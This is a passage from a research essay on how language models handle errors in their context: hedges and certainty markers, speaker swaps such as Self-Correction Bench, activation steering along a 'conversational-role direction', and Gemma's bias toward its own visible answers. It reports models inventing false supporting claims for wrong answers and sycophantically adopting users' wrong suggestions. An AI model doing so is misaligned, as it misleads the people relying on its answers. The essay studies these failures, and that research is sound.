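Another of their results makes this quite plausible. They sampled 20 answers to each question and examined the cases where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers tended to agree, and for many questions they were all the same. Each answer was sampled without the others in context, so a model can repeat an error without any commitment to it.

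The number of options also affects the comparison between question sets. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, while those in MuSR have fewer. Two random wrong guesses will match half the time with three options, but only one time in nine with ten. The high figures for MuSR are therefore partly due to chance. To test for commitment, the researchers could insert a wrong first answer for some questions and leave it out for others, then compare how often the model gives that answer.

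Shen and Yao also tested how Qwen3-8B chooses between its own answers. They stopped its reasoning partway through and recorded the answer it favoured at that point. When this differed from its final answer, they asked the model to choose between the two, without telling it which was which. It chose the final answer 98% of the time on MuSR and 95% on MMLU-Pro. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer 0% of the time on MuSR and 7% on MMLU-Pro.

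A model that simply stuck to whatever it had stated first would have done the opposite. Three other models that read the two pieces of reasoning also preferred the final answer, so the model wasn't just favoring its own work. Their majority chose the final answer 93% of the time on MuSR and 92% on MMLU-Pro, but only 70% and 62% when they read summaries of similar length instead. Longer reasoning seems to have been more persuasive, regardless of who wrote it.

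Other recent work may be closer to commitment. According to Shen and Yao, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models form strong early preferences for an answer, which leads them to overthink, and Yeom and colleagues (2026) found that larger models can settle on a wrong answer even though they retain the right one. But an early preference can shape what a model writes before it has stated anything, so we can explain both findings without assuming that the model infers an author who stands by their words.

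These results complicate the earlier finding that thinking protected Qwen3 models from errors in a running total. In that task, the models could easily recalculate the total when they were allowed to think. Thinking helps much less when the model is likely to misunderstand the problem the same way on its second attempt.

### Copying a pattern in the context

The main rival explanation is that models continue patterns without inferring anything about an author. It is strongest for the running totals. A history with many wrong totals is a long series of examples in which an incorrect number follows a word, and models are very good at learning from examples in their context. Sinha and colleagues suggest this explanation, and note that the same ability lets a model benefit from correct examples in a prompt.

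They also compare the effect to how models' personalities drift during long conversations, in this case "toward a personality that makes errors", which is close to reliability inference. The two explanations predict the same result in this experiment, as they do for the false statements that Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B.

Researchers could plant errors with a recognisable pattern to test whether a model is copying the errors or has inferred a careless writer. If every wrong total in the history were 10 too high, a model that copies the pattern should also give totals that are 10 too high. A model that had inferred a careless writer should make a wider variety of mistakes. It should also become less accurate on unrelated questions, such as what a country's capital is, in the same conversation.

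Copying is a less convincing explanation for snowballed errors. When GPT-4 claimed that Hale had attended the University of Pennsylvania's law school, the question had mentioned the university but not Hale or the law school. At most, the model copied a familiar form of answer, "Yes" followed by an example. It still had to choose details that would make the example fit.

For altered reasoning, copying and commitment predict the same answer. In the problem about John, both predict 180 miles, because that is the last number in the text. Asking how long John needs to get home at 80 mph would help a little to distinguish them. A model that builds on the error should answer two and a quarter hours, which appears nowhere in the context, and one that has corrected it should answer about 34 minutes. But a model that treats every statement in its context as true would also build on the error, without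 representing who made it.

### Base models and post-trained models

The experiments differ in so many ways that they can't show what post-training does to a model's response to errors:

| Experiment | Models | Source of the error | Main result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Assistants | The model | False claims in support of a wrong answer | Commitment |
| Sinha and colleagues | Assistants, and reasoning models | Planted | More new errors, except in thinking mode | Reliability inference |
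| *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* | Base models | Planted, and the model | Some corrections, more with a cue | Commitment |
| Shen and Yao | A reasoning model and an assistant | The model | Wrong first answers often return | Possibly commitment |

The base models and assistants in this table were tested under different conditions, so the table doesn't show that base models correct errors and assistants defend them. The base models were usually continuing text that ended in "Wait,", while the assistants in the snowballing experiment had just given a one-word answer that called for an explanation. The base models were also solving problems whose answers they could recalculate from the question.

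The evidence suggests that both tendencies begin before post-training. The base models gave a higher probability to the wrong answer that matched flawed reasoning, and Pythia, another base model, became less certain of facts after false statements. Post-training might still strengthen either tendency or weaken it, as thinking seems to have done for running totals.

OLMo-2 would suit a direct comparison because both its base models and the assistants made from them are public. Researchers could give each pair the same flawed solution as plain text, with no chat labels and no cue. They could then measure separately how likely each model is to retract the error explicitly and how likely it is to give the right answer without comment. If Tsui's explanation is right, retractions should be rarer in the assistant than in the base model. If the single-author account is right, they should already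 be rare in the base model when the solution reads like a published one.

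## Hedges: how expressions of doubt and certainty change the continuation

Most of the planted errors so far were flat statements, with nothing to show how sure the writer was. Real writers often do show it, using words and phrases that linguists call epistemic markers. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, sort these markers into types, which the wrong date for the Great Fire can illustrate:

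| Type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge: approximator | Blurs the claim itself | "The fire broke out around 1660" |
| Hedge: plausibility shield | Weakens the writer's commitment | "I think the fire broke out in 1660" |
| Booster | Strengthens the writer's commitment | "I'm certain the fire broke out in 1660" |
| Factive verb | Takes the claim for granted | "We realize the fire broke out in 1660" |
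| Evidential marker | Points to a source | "Wikipedia says the fire broke out in 1660" |

A booster such as "I'm certain" states that the writer is sure, which a reader can dispute, whereas a factive verb such as "realize" treats the claim as something everyone already accepts. Both "We realize the fire broke out in 1660" and "We didn't realize the fire broke out in 1660" take the date for granted.

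Evidential markers can express certainty or doubt, as in "Wikipedia confirms" and "rumor says". They also make corrections harder to classify, because someone who writes that Wikipedia gives the date as 1660 can add that Wikipedia is wrong without retracting anything.

### What a hedge reveals about the writer

A hedge could make a correction more or less likely, because a correction needs a writer who finds out the right date and is then willing to give it:

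P(correction) = P(finds the right date) × P(corrects the text | finds the right date)

Suppose that after a flat statement these probabilities are 20% and 5%, so the writer corrects 1% of errors. A writer who hedges is less bound to the claim, so the second probability might rise to 40%. But this writer may also know less about the period. If the first probability falls to 10%, the correction rate is 4%. If it falls to 2%, the rate is only 0.8%, which is lower than after the flat statement. (All of these numbers are invented.)

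The best-known experiment on epistemic markers shows whether a model treats a confident writer as knowledgeable, although it didn't measure corrections.

### Fifty ways to introduce an answer

Zhou and colleagues put a marker between a trivia question and its answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's", and had a model complete the sentence. They wrote fifty markers, of which 31 weaken the claim, 18 strengthen it and one is a plain "It's". They took 200 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, plus a set of 53 about capital cities. An answer counted as right if the correct word appeared within the next ten tokens.

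Davinci, the largest of the original GPT-3 base models, was less accurate after expressions of certainty than after expressions of doubt, averaging 40% and 47% respectively. On TriviaQA, its accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". The most extreme result was for capital cities, where accuracy fell to 14% after "We realize it's", although many other openings gave perfect scores. If the model inferred a competent author from expressions of certainty, we would expect the opposite pattern, because someone who is certain of a capital is more likely to know it than someone who is guessing.

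Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to factive verbs, and their averages make it possible to estimate how much of it these verbs explain. They class 11 of the 18 strengthening expressions as factive. If every expression has equal weight, the average for the other seven in davinci is (18 × 39.2 − 11 × 34.7) / 7, or about 46%. The same calculation for all six models gives:

| Model | Weakening | Strengthening | Factive | Strengthening but not factive (estimate) |
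|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | 7.9% | 9.1% | 7.8% | 11% |
| GPT-3 babbage | 27.2% | 25.7% | 23.7% | 29% |
| GPT-3 curie | 33.3% | 31.3% | 29.3% | 34% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 46.8% | 39.2% | 34.7% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 64.2% | 58.9% | 55.5% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 79.3% | 77.1% | 83% |

Without the factive verbs, expressions of certainty did about as well as expressions of doubt. The comparison is rough because both groups include some phrases that cite a source, which tended to help. But it suggests that certainty itself did little harm. It didn't help much either, which is still a problem for the idea that these models infer a competent author from confident words.

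The factive verbs may have done badly for a simpler reason. People usually follow "We realize it's" with something like "a long wait", not the name of a city. A model that continued this way would score zero without naming a wrong capital.

One result does fit the idea that the model infers something about the writer. After a weakening expression, davinci spread its probability slightly more evenly over the alternatives to its top answer, as a model should if it has inferred that the writer is considering several answers.

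### Who writes "I'm sure"

Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. In its section from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, certainty markers appear 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. Uncertainty markers are more common in answers, at 436 per million words compared with 222 in questions. Because people asking for help express certainty more often than people giving it, a model that imitates them might link certainty with not knowing the answer.

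Some writers use expressions of doubt and certainty for purposes other than showing how confident they are in a fact. In the sampled questions, people often wrote "I'm sure" to admit ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In the answers, "I think" was often a polite way to give an instruction or correct someone. A hedge used this way suggests a knowledgeable writer.

The difference in certainty markers comes almost entirely from "I know", which accounts for 245 of the 280 markers in questions and 69 of the 104 in answers. Without it, the rates are nearly equal, at about 34 and 35 per million words. "I know" isn't one of the fifty openings, although "We know it's" is. The difference in uncertainty markers is more robust because, although "I think" contributes most of it, "it could be", "it might be" and "it should be" are also more common in answers.

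The single-author account could accommodate this explanation by adding genre, so that the model infers whether the writer is asking or answering as well as how confident they are. However, the prompts already marked the start of the answer with "A:". Suppose this label leads the model to assign a 95% probability that the writer is answering. Certainty markers are 2.7 times as common in questions as in answers, so "I know" would lower that probability only to about 88%. Without "I know", it would stay close to 95%.

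So far, the genre explanation only fits a result that was already known. It would be predictive if researchers could use it to identify in advance which markers help. "It must be" is nearly twice as common in answers as in questions, and it did better than any other marker on the *Jeopardy!* questions. "I'm certain" is more common in questions and did poorly on TriviaQA. Two phrases are not much evidence, but someone could run the same comparison on all fifty. A stronger test would be to train small models on text in which confident writers are usually right, then on text in which they are usually wrong, and see whether the effect of "I'm certain" reverses.

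The best evidence that models learn how people use particular phrases comes from prompts with percentages. When Zhou and colleagues added percentages to prompts, as in "I'm 90% sure it's", performance usually peaked between 70% and 90% and dropped at 100%. They then read 100 uses of "100%" on Stack Exchange. Writers expressed uncertainty in 22 of them, with phrases like "I'm not 100% sure", and complete certainty in only three.

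### When the doubtful claim is already in the text

In those prompts, the model had to supply the claim that followed the marker. A more useful test of the single-author account would put a wrong claim in the context and vary how firmly someone states it.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested expressions of doubt and certainty on 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. Before each multiple-choice question, they placed a sentence suggesting a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer might be B", "I'm quite sure the answer is B" or "I insist the answer is B". They then measured, in log-odds, how much the sentence reduced the model's preference for the right answer over B. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 80% and B 10% favours the right answer by 8 to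 1. A reduction of one unit of log-odds lowers this to about 3 to 1.

Stronger wording moved the models further towards the wrong answer, and this was already true of the base models. The pattern reversed for reported claims, where "a professor insisted" moved models less than "a professor said". Perhaps a writer who chooses "insisted" usually doesn't fully endorse the professor's claim.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, found a similar effect in six assistants on questions with no agreed answer, such as whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly. They compared how often a model gave a particular verdict when the prompt leaned towards it and when it leaned against it. With plain statements, Mistral Large 3 gave the verdict about 3.5 times as often when the prompt leaned towards it at low commitment ("I think maybe"), and about 5 times as often at high commitment ("I'm certain").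 There were exceptions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which tended to move against the suggestion on debate questions when the wording was most certain.

A simple inference about the writer predicts the direction of these results. They don't show whether the model treats a writer who hedges as less committed or less knowledgeable, since either would make the claim less persuasive. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) varied only apparent knowledge, by telling four recent assistants, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, what percentage of earlier questions a source had answered correctly. The models adopted the source's wrong answer more often as that percentage rose. Models therefore respond to a source's reliability even when its commitment to the claim stays the same, but no comparable experiment has varied commitment alone.

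Much of the effect may come from the answer appearing in the text, rather than from anything about the writer. Yao and colleagues found that the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse any answer, moved models at least half as far as a professor's statement that the answer was B. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that, for short factual answers, the wording around a user's suggestion matters very little compared with the suggested answer itself. Any test of hedges therefore has to control for the mere presence of the wrong date.

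### Assistants seldom hedge their own answers

If an assistant never hedges, its own earlier replies will always read like the text of someone who sounds sure.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine assistants from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. With an ordinary prompt, about 5% of the answers expressed certainty or doubt. (The figure is 0% in the paper's table of results.) When the researchers varied the instructions, including many that asked for a level of confidence, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. The confident answers were right only 53% of the time, compared with 32% for the doubtful ones.

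They traced the preference for certainty to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of replies and then scores new replies during training. Base models and models trained only on demonstrations expressed doubt more often than certainty. After reinforcement learning, models expressed certainty more often than doubt. An open reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86.

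The human choices behind such scores were less one-sided. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the replies that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, and expressions of certainty appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%. People mostly preferred replies with neither. A finished assistant's hedging habits are therefore poor evidence of what its base model learned from human authors.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that later assistants still gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge. When they did hedge, they were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% when they didn't. A hedge from these assistants is therefore only a weak sign of ignorance. Using hedges to separate right answers from wrong ones scored 0.56, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

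### Whether "perhaps" has a stable meaning

A model might reliably use "perhaps" for one level of confidence and "probably" for another, even if people use those words differently. Liu and Cohan's *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026) tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

They instructed each model to use at most one marker per sentence when it was uncertain. To estimate the model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted it. If three out of ten did, the confidence was 0.7. They then averaged the confidence of all the sentences that contained a given marker to get that marker's value for the model and question set. They also treated having no hedge as a marker.

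A marker's value, measured on one part of a question set, predicted the model's confidence on the rest of that set fairly well, with an average error between 0.08 and 0.16. On a different question set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The values within a question set were also close together, with a standard deviation between 8% and 29% of their average, so many markers went with nearly the same confidence.

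Most models ranked the markers in a similar order across question sets, but largely because unhedged sentences had a consistent place in the ranking. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39, but for Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest models, it almost didn't change.

In their own answers, these models could therefore distinguish hedging from not hedging much better than they could distinguish one hedge from another. They may distinguish other people's hedges more finely, as the models tested by Yao and colleagues seem to. Shen and Yao also found that a model can give the same wrong answer many times, so agreement between samples doesn't show that the model knows the answer.

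### The missing test

A direct test would be to plant the same error with and without a hedge and compare how often the model corrects it. A short search found no such experiment. Yao and colleagues come closest, but they measured whether a model adopts someone's wrong answer to a question, rather than having it continue a passage by the person who made the mistake.

The researchers would start with facts that the model gets right when asked separately. They would then write passages that contain the wrong date, such as these:

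- **Plain:** "The Great Fire broke out in 1660."
- **Hedged:** "I think the Great Fire broke out in 1660."
- **Boosted:** "I'm certain the Great Fire broke out in 1660."
- **Provisional:** "For this chapter, I'll take it that the Great Fire broke out in 1660."
- **Ignorant:** "I know little about this period. The Great Fire broke out in 1660."

The provisional version lowers commitment without admitting much ignorance, while the ignorant version admits ignorance without lowering commitment much. Comparing the hedged version with these two would show which part of a hedge changes the continuation. Everything after the date should be identical across versions, with no cue such as "Wait". *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people judge a model's explanations, is a useful precedent because it assigned hedged, neutral or confident wording at random, whether or not the reasoning contained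 an error.

The test also needs the same passages with the right date, 1666. A hedge might lead a model to write "Actually, no" after any claim, true or false. The model would then correct 1660 more often without using any information about the fire. The passage should also go on to other facts, so that researchers can count unrelated errors.

| What happens after a hedge | What it would suggest |
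|---|---|
| More corrections of 1660, and no more errors about other facts | The model infers a less committed writer |
| More corrections of 1660, and more errors about other facts | The model infers a writer who is both less committed and less reliable |
| More errors about other facts, but no more corrections | The model infers only a less reliable writer |
| More rejections of both 1660 and 1666 | The model continues the doubt whether or not the date is right |
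| Fewer corrections of 1660 | The writer's apparent ignorance outweighs the weaker commitment |

Explicit retractions are probably rare, so researchers would need about 2,300 independent continuations of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%. It would take less computation to read the probabilities directly, by comparing the probability the model assigns to "Actually, it was 1666" with the probability it assigns to the remark about Charles II.

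Measuring probabilities would also make it easier to compare base models with assistants. Yao and colleagues found that post-training makes models' answers much harder to change, so a hedge could shift the probabilities equally in both kinds of model and still change fewer of the assistant's answers. If hedges affect corrections only after post-training, the cause is unlikely to be an author inferred from ordinary documents.

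## Speaker swaps: the same error attributed to someone else

Adding a hedge changes a sentence's words, which can affect the text that follows for reasons unrelated to the writer's commitment. A speaker swap avoids this by keeping the sentence and changing only who says it. In the interview about the Great Fire, the historian should question the date 1660 less often after stating it than after the interviewer states it.

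If the model is copying earlier errors, it shouldn't matter who made them. The difficulty of the topic and the model's knowledge of the fire don't depend on the speaker either. A speaker swap is therefore the clearest test of the single-author account, provided nothing else changes with the speaker. Existing experiments don't quite meet that condition. Most move an error between the user's turn and a chat assistant's, which can also change what the model has to write next.

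### One error in two places

The most detailed experiment of this kind is Tsui's Self-Correction Bench (2025, since revised). In its 1 + 1 example, Tsui put "The answer is 3." at the start of the assistant's turn, and the model ended the turn without correcting it. When he put the same sentence in the user's message, the model replied that this was incorrect and that the answer was 2.

He calls the gap between these conditions the self-correction blind spot:

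blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

Accuracy here is how often the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. On one set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant from Meta, was right 1.9% of the time when the error was in its own turn and 65.2% when it was in the user's. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1%. A value of zero would mean the label made no difference, and a negative value would mean the model did better with errors in its own turn.

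Tsui tested 14 open assistants without any reasoning mode switched on. Their average accuracy on his three question sets was:

| Question set | Planted error | Assistant's turn | User's turn | Assistant's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 (286 trivial questions) | A wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3 | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC (1,313 school mathematics problems) | A mistake that GPT-4.1 added to the working | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
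| PRM800K-SC (448 harder mathematics problems) | A real mistake by a language model | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. It also appeared in two older Anthropic assistants, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On problems about logic and tracking objects, it averaged 62.8% across four open assistants.

The single-author account predicts this pattern for two speakers, where one keeps to a statement and the other is free to object. The pattern also rules out a lack of information as the main explanation, because a model that corrects an error in the user's turn must have the information needed to correct it.

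### What else changes with the label

An error in the user's turn calls for a reply, but when the error ends the assistant's turn, the reply may already be complete. After "The answer is 3.", a model may stop simply because short answers usually end there, so leaving the error uncorrected hardly counts as defending it.

The results for the trivial questions suggest that this matters. Nine of the 14 assistants corrected more than half of the errors in their own turn, while the other five corrected fewer than 14%. One of those five, Qwen3-14B, corrected 0.4% of the trivial errors but 25.4% of the errors in the hardest set. It probably treated the short answer as finished, rather than being more committed to 1 + 1 = 3 than to a mistake in a long solution.

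A new turn also lets the model solve the problem from the beginning. The scoring counts a correct final answer whether or not the reply mentions the error, so some apparent corrections of users may be fresh solutions. Many were probably explicit corrections, though, since errors in the user's turn led to 179.5% more correction markers than errors in the assistant's turn on GSM8K-SC, and 73.6% more on PRM800K-SC.

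The blind spot can also mislead because it is a ratio. On the hardest set, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a blind spot of 88.9%, but its accuracy was low in both conditions, at 2.0% and 18.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller blind spot of 57.2% on the trivial questions, although its accuracy differed much more between the two conditions, by 57 percentage points.

Tsui used greedy decoding, which can hide corrections, but sampling at a temperature of 0.6 gave similar results.

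His results concern roles rather than authors because the role label and the position change together. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tries to isolate the effect of the label by keeping a false claim byte-for-byte identical and gradually changing what surrounds it. The claim appears first as an unmarked part of the model's own text, then in bare brackets, then after a prefix tag, then inside a wrapper that names no role, and finally under a role tag that presents it as coming from memory.

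Part of the increase in explicit corrections came from marking a boundary around the claim, and the rest came from adding the role tag. The samples were small, at 30 for each combination of model and domain. Still, a pair of brackets doesn't indicate that someone else wrote the words inside them, so some of the effect of moving an error may have nothing to do with its author. The role tag is better evidence that authorship matters, although material from memory may also seem more open to checking than a sentence in an answer.

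### Whether a planted error counts as the model's own

When an experimenter inserts an error into an assistant's turn, nothing in the context shows that the assistant didn't write it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), the experimenters secretly replace every "the" in a model's answer with another word, then let the model continue from the altered text, with some odd results.

In one case, the question was how many days there are in a week, and the word "rowboat" was inserted into Qwen2.5-72B's answer. The model then apologized and explained what it had meant to say. In another case, Qwen2.5-14B treated the inserted word "doormat" as a typo in the user's question.

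The apology is a reasonable prediction of how someone would continue after typing "rowboat" by accident. The reply about the user's typing error attributes the word to the user, who never used it. These two examples show that a model can misidentify the source of an error even when the role labels are clear, but they don't show how often either reaction occurs.

Tsui also tested errors that models had really made and left uncorrected. Accuracy in the assistant's turn was therefore zero by definition, and the formula for the blind spot was no use. When he presented the errors as the user's, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the errors.

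He treats these figures as a lower bound on how many of their own errors the models knew enough to catch. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. A few of the corrections could also be luck, because a second attempt at a difficult question sometimes succeeds. Asking the question again with no answer in the context would show how many corrections were luck.

Even so, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct corrected 65.2% of the planted errors in school mathematics when they came from the user, but only 9.9% of its own errors from a collection called ProcessBench. Leaving out the olympiad-level problems raises the second figure only to 12.4%. Experiments with planted errors can therefore show that the label matters, but they probably exaggerate how many of a model's everyday mistakes changing the label would fix.

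Speaker swaps could also understate how favourably a model treats its own work. According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rate actions more favourably when the position in the conversation implies that the actions are theirs, and the effect is strongest for actions they have just generated.

### A direction for the conversational role

To find out how the label has its effect, Tsui recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last token of an error, once with the error in the assistant's turn and once with it in the user's. He calls the average difference between the two the conversational-role direction. From the middle layers onwards, the directions for the three question sets were more alike than chance would explain, so they don't depend much on what the error is about.

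He then left the error in the assistant's turn and subtracted a multiple of this direction from the activations at one layer. This moves them towards what they would be if the user had made the error. He calculated the direction from GSM8K-SC and used it on all three sets. Subtracting three times the direction gave these accuracies:

| Model and question set | No steering | Role direction | Random direction | Error in the user's turn |
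|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SCLI5 | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama, GSM8K-SC | 1.9% | 25.8% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama, PRM800K-SC | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen, SCLI5 | 55.9% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen, GSM8K-SC | 19.0% | 31.4% | 19.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen, PRM800K-SC | 14.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% | 57.6% |

The role direction worked better than a random one in every case except Qwen on the trivial questions, where the difference was too small to be conclusive. Role information therefore affects what these models write. But steering closed only part of the gap between the two turns. On GSM8K-SC, it closed about 38% for Llama and 18% for Qwen.

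Subtracting five times the direction raised Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K-SC to 60.8% but reduced Llama's accuracy on the trivial questions to 27.3%. At this strength, Llama sometimes wrote the label that opens an assistant's turn and then corrected the error, as though the text so far had been a message from the user.

This suggests that the direction may partly represent the end of a turn. Llama could have corrected the error because the activations now indicated that someone else had made it, or that it was time to reply. Steering along the direction can't separate these explanations, because the label and the position changed together in the examples Tsui used to calculate it.

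### "Wait" in the assistant's turn

Adding "Wait" after an error in the assistant's turn reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would bring a 64.5% rate down to about 7%. It also raised accuracy by 156%. "But" and "However" also helped, but less. Qwen3-14B's average score across the three question sets rose from 11.7% to 86.8% with "Wait", slightly above its 84.3% in thinking mode without the cue.

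Some of this benefit probably comes from keeping the turn open, as in the tests by Chang and colleagues, because a model is unlikely to end its turn right after "Wait".

To check whether "Wait" works by making the model treat its own text as the user's, Tsui measured how far the word moved the activations along the role direction. The shift was equivalent to subtracting 0.09 times the direction in Llama and 0.01 times in Qwen, whereas he used 3 times the direction for steering. "Wait" therefore seems to work almost independently of the role direction, at least in the layer he examined.

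The single-author account can explain this, because "Wait" suggests that the same person is still speaking and has just noticed something. But a model that had learned only which words tend to follow "Wait" could give the same result.

### Training on corrections

In another experiment, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA for two epochs on 5,306 examples from a collection of traces from reasoning models. The blind spot, averaged over the three sets, fell from about 90% to 22%, a relative reduction of 76.0%.

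On GSM8K-SC, accuracy with the error in the assistant's turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Accuracy with the error in the user's turn fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which exaggerates the reduction in the blind spot. If that accuracy had stayed the same, the blind spot on this set would have been 44% instead of 35%, still a substantial improvement. Over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model must have learned something more general than how to solve these problems.

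DeepSeek trained two other models from Llama assistants or their base models, using about 600,000 reasoning examples. These models' blind spots were on average 84.1% smaller than those of the corresponding Llama assistants. The larger model reached the right answer on GSM8K-SC 91.6% of the time when the error was in its own turn and 88.9% of the time when it was in the user's, a blind spot of −3.1%.

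The reasoning models Tsui tested typically had small or negative blind spots, but DeepSeek's smaller model, for example, still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions. A model may treat an answer such as "The answer is 3." as complete even after training on many corrections in longer working.

### Whether post-training is the cause

Tsui concludes that the blind spot comes from the mix of post-training data. He cites the near absence of correction markers in ordinary post-training datasets and the effect of adding examples that contain corrections.

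The training experiment shows that such examples can reduce the blind spot, but not that their absence caused it. A base model might instead have learned from published books that writers rarely retract anything. Training it on thousands of corrections would weaken that tendency too, and the results would look much the same.

None of the 14 models is a base model, so the results include no comparison from before post-training. Base models corrected some planted errors in other experiments, but those experiments didn't move the errors between speakers. Tsui counted markers in public datasets, which may not be the ones developers used for these 14 assistants.

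Some of his own evidence points to pretraining. He suggests that "Wait" works because models learned during pretraining that people often reconsider a claim after a word like this. LoRA's success also suggests that the assistant had already learned much of what it needed. LoRA had failed with Ye and colleagues' small models, which were trained only on error-free solutions. The tasks were different, but Llama's training data presumably included many corrections from the web.

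Post-training teaches a model how to use the user and assistant labels and when to end a reply, so it must contribute to any gap in error correction that depends on either. It may have created the reluctance to correct errors, or it may have attached an existing reluctance to the assistant's label. Testing a base model on a plain transcript would help to settle this. The base model should treat a speaker's own errors much like anyone else's if post-training is the whole cause, but should already treat them differently if the single-author account is right.

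### An answer credited to another model

Another way to change the speaker is to tell the model that someone else gave the answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's assistant Gemma 3 12B in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked it 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak.

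A second message gave advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The researchers left the first answer visible in some versions and replaced it with "xx" in others.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the researchers hid its first answer and in 13.1% when they showed it. With blank advice, it never changed a visible answer. With opposing advice, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from psychology for people's tendency to favour an option because they have already chosen it.

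The bias disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the original answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 31.3% of cases when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, which is not a significant difference.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can be more committed to a statement because the statement is its own. It also avoids a weakness of Self-Correction Bench, because Gemma had to give a final answer instead of ending its turn. However, naming a different source adds words to the prompt, so the swap changes more than the speaker.

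Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma was just copying its first answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its right answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the answer in 74.5% of these cases, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer, so it must have used the question as well as the earlier answer. The result shows a limit to commitment, since Gemma usually abandoned a planted answer that was obviously wrong.

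Another check used invented cities, with all their latitudes given in the prompt. The bias was about as strong as before: the model changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. The model therefore wasn't favouring its earlier answer merely because the context contained that answer but not the facts.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible. All the models in this comparison had gone through post-training.

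The researchers suggest that a model may treat a visible answer as a substitute for the evidence behind it. This closely resembles the self-delusion in the example with the two boxes. Gemma's first answer added no new information, yet seeing it raised the model's confidence in that option by about 21 percentage points. But this doesn't explain why an answer from a similar model, which should also be some evidence about the latitude, seems to have had no effect on Gemma.

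### Overreaction to opposing advice

A committed author should give objections too little weight. Gemma gave them too much. Kumaran and colleagues compared its confidence with that of an ideal observer who updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is 80% confident in option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses a. The probability that b is right should fall to:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

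This is a drop of 17 percentage points. With its first answer hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice 2.58 times as strongly as the ideal observer, on average. In this example, its confidence would fall by about 43 points to 37%, and it would switch its answer to a. Its reaction to supporting advice was close to ideal, at 1.095 times as strong as the ideal observer's.

Gemma also reacted to advice that contained no information. When its initial confidence was below 77%, it usually followed opposing advice from an adviser who was right 50% of the time on two-option questions, which is no better than chance.

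Opposing advice also had twice the ideal effect when the model's answer was visible, after the researchers subtracted the boost in confidence from seeing it. The overreaction therefore isn't limited to cases where the model has no visible answer to be committed to. The boost raised Gemma's starting confidence so much that it still ended up about 9 percentage points too confident, even though it overreacted to the advice. Looking only at the final result, we might wrongly conclude that it had discounted the advice.

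The single-author account could explain the boost, but the overreaction needs another cause. The researchers suggest reinforcement learning from human feedback, which may teach assistants to defer to whoever disagrees with them. They note that ordinary sycophancy isn't a complete explanation, because it should also make a model overreact to agreement.

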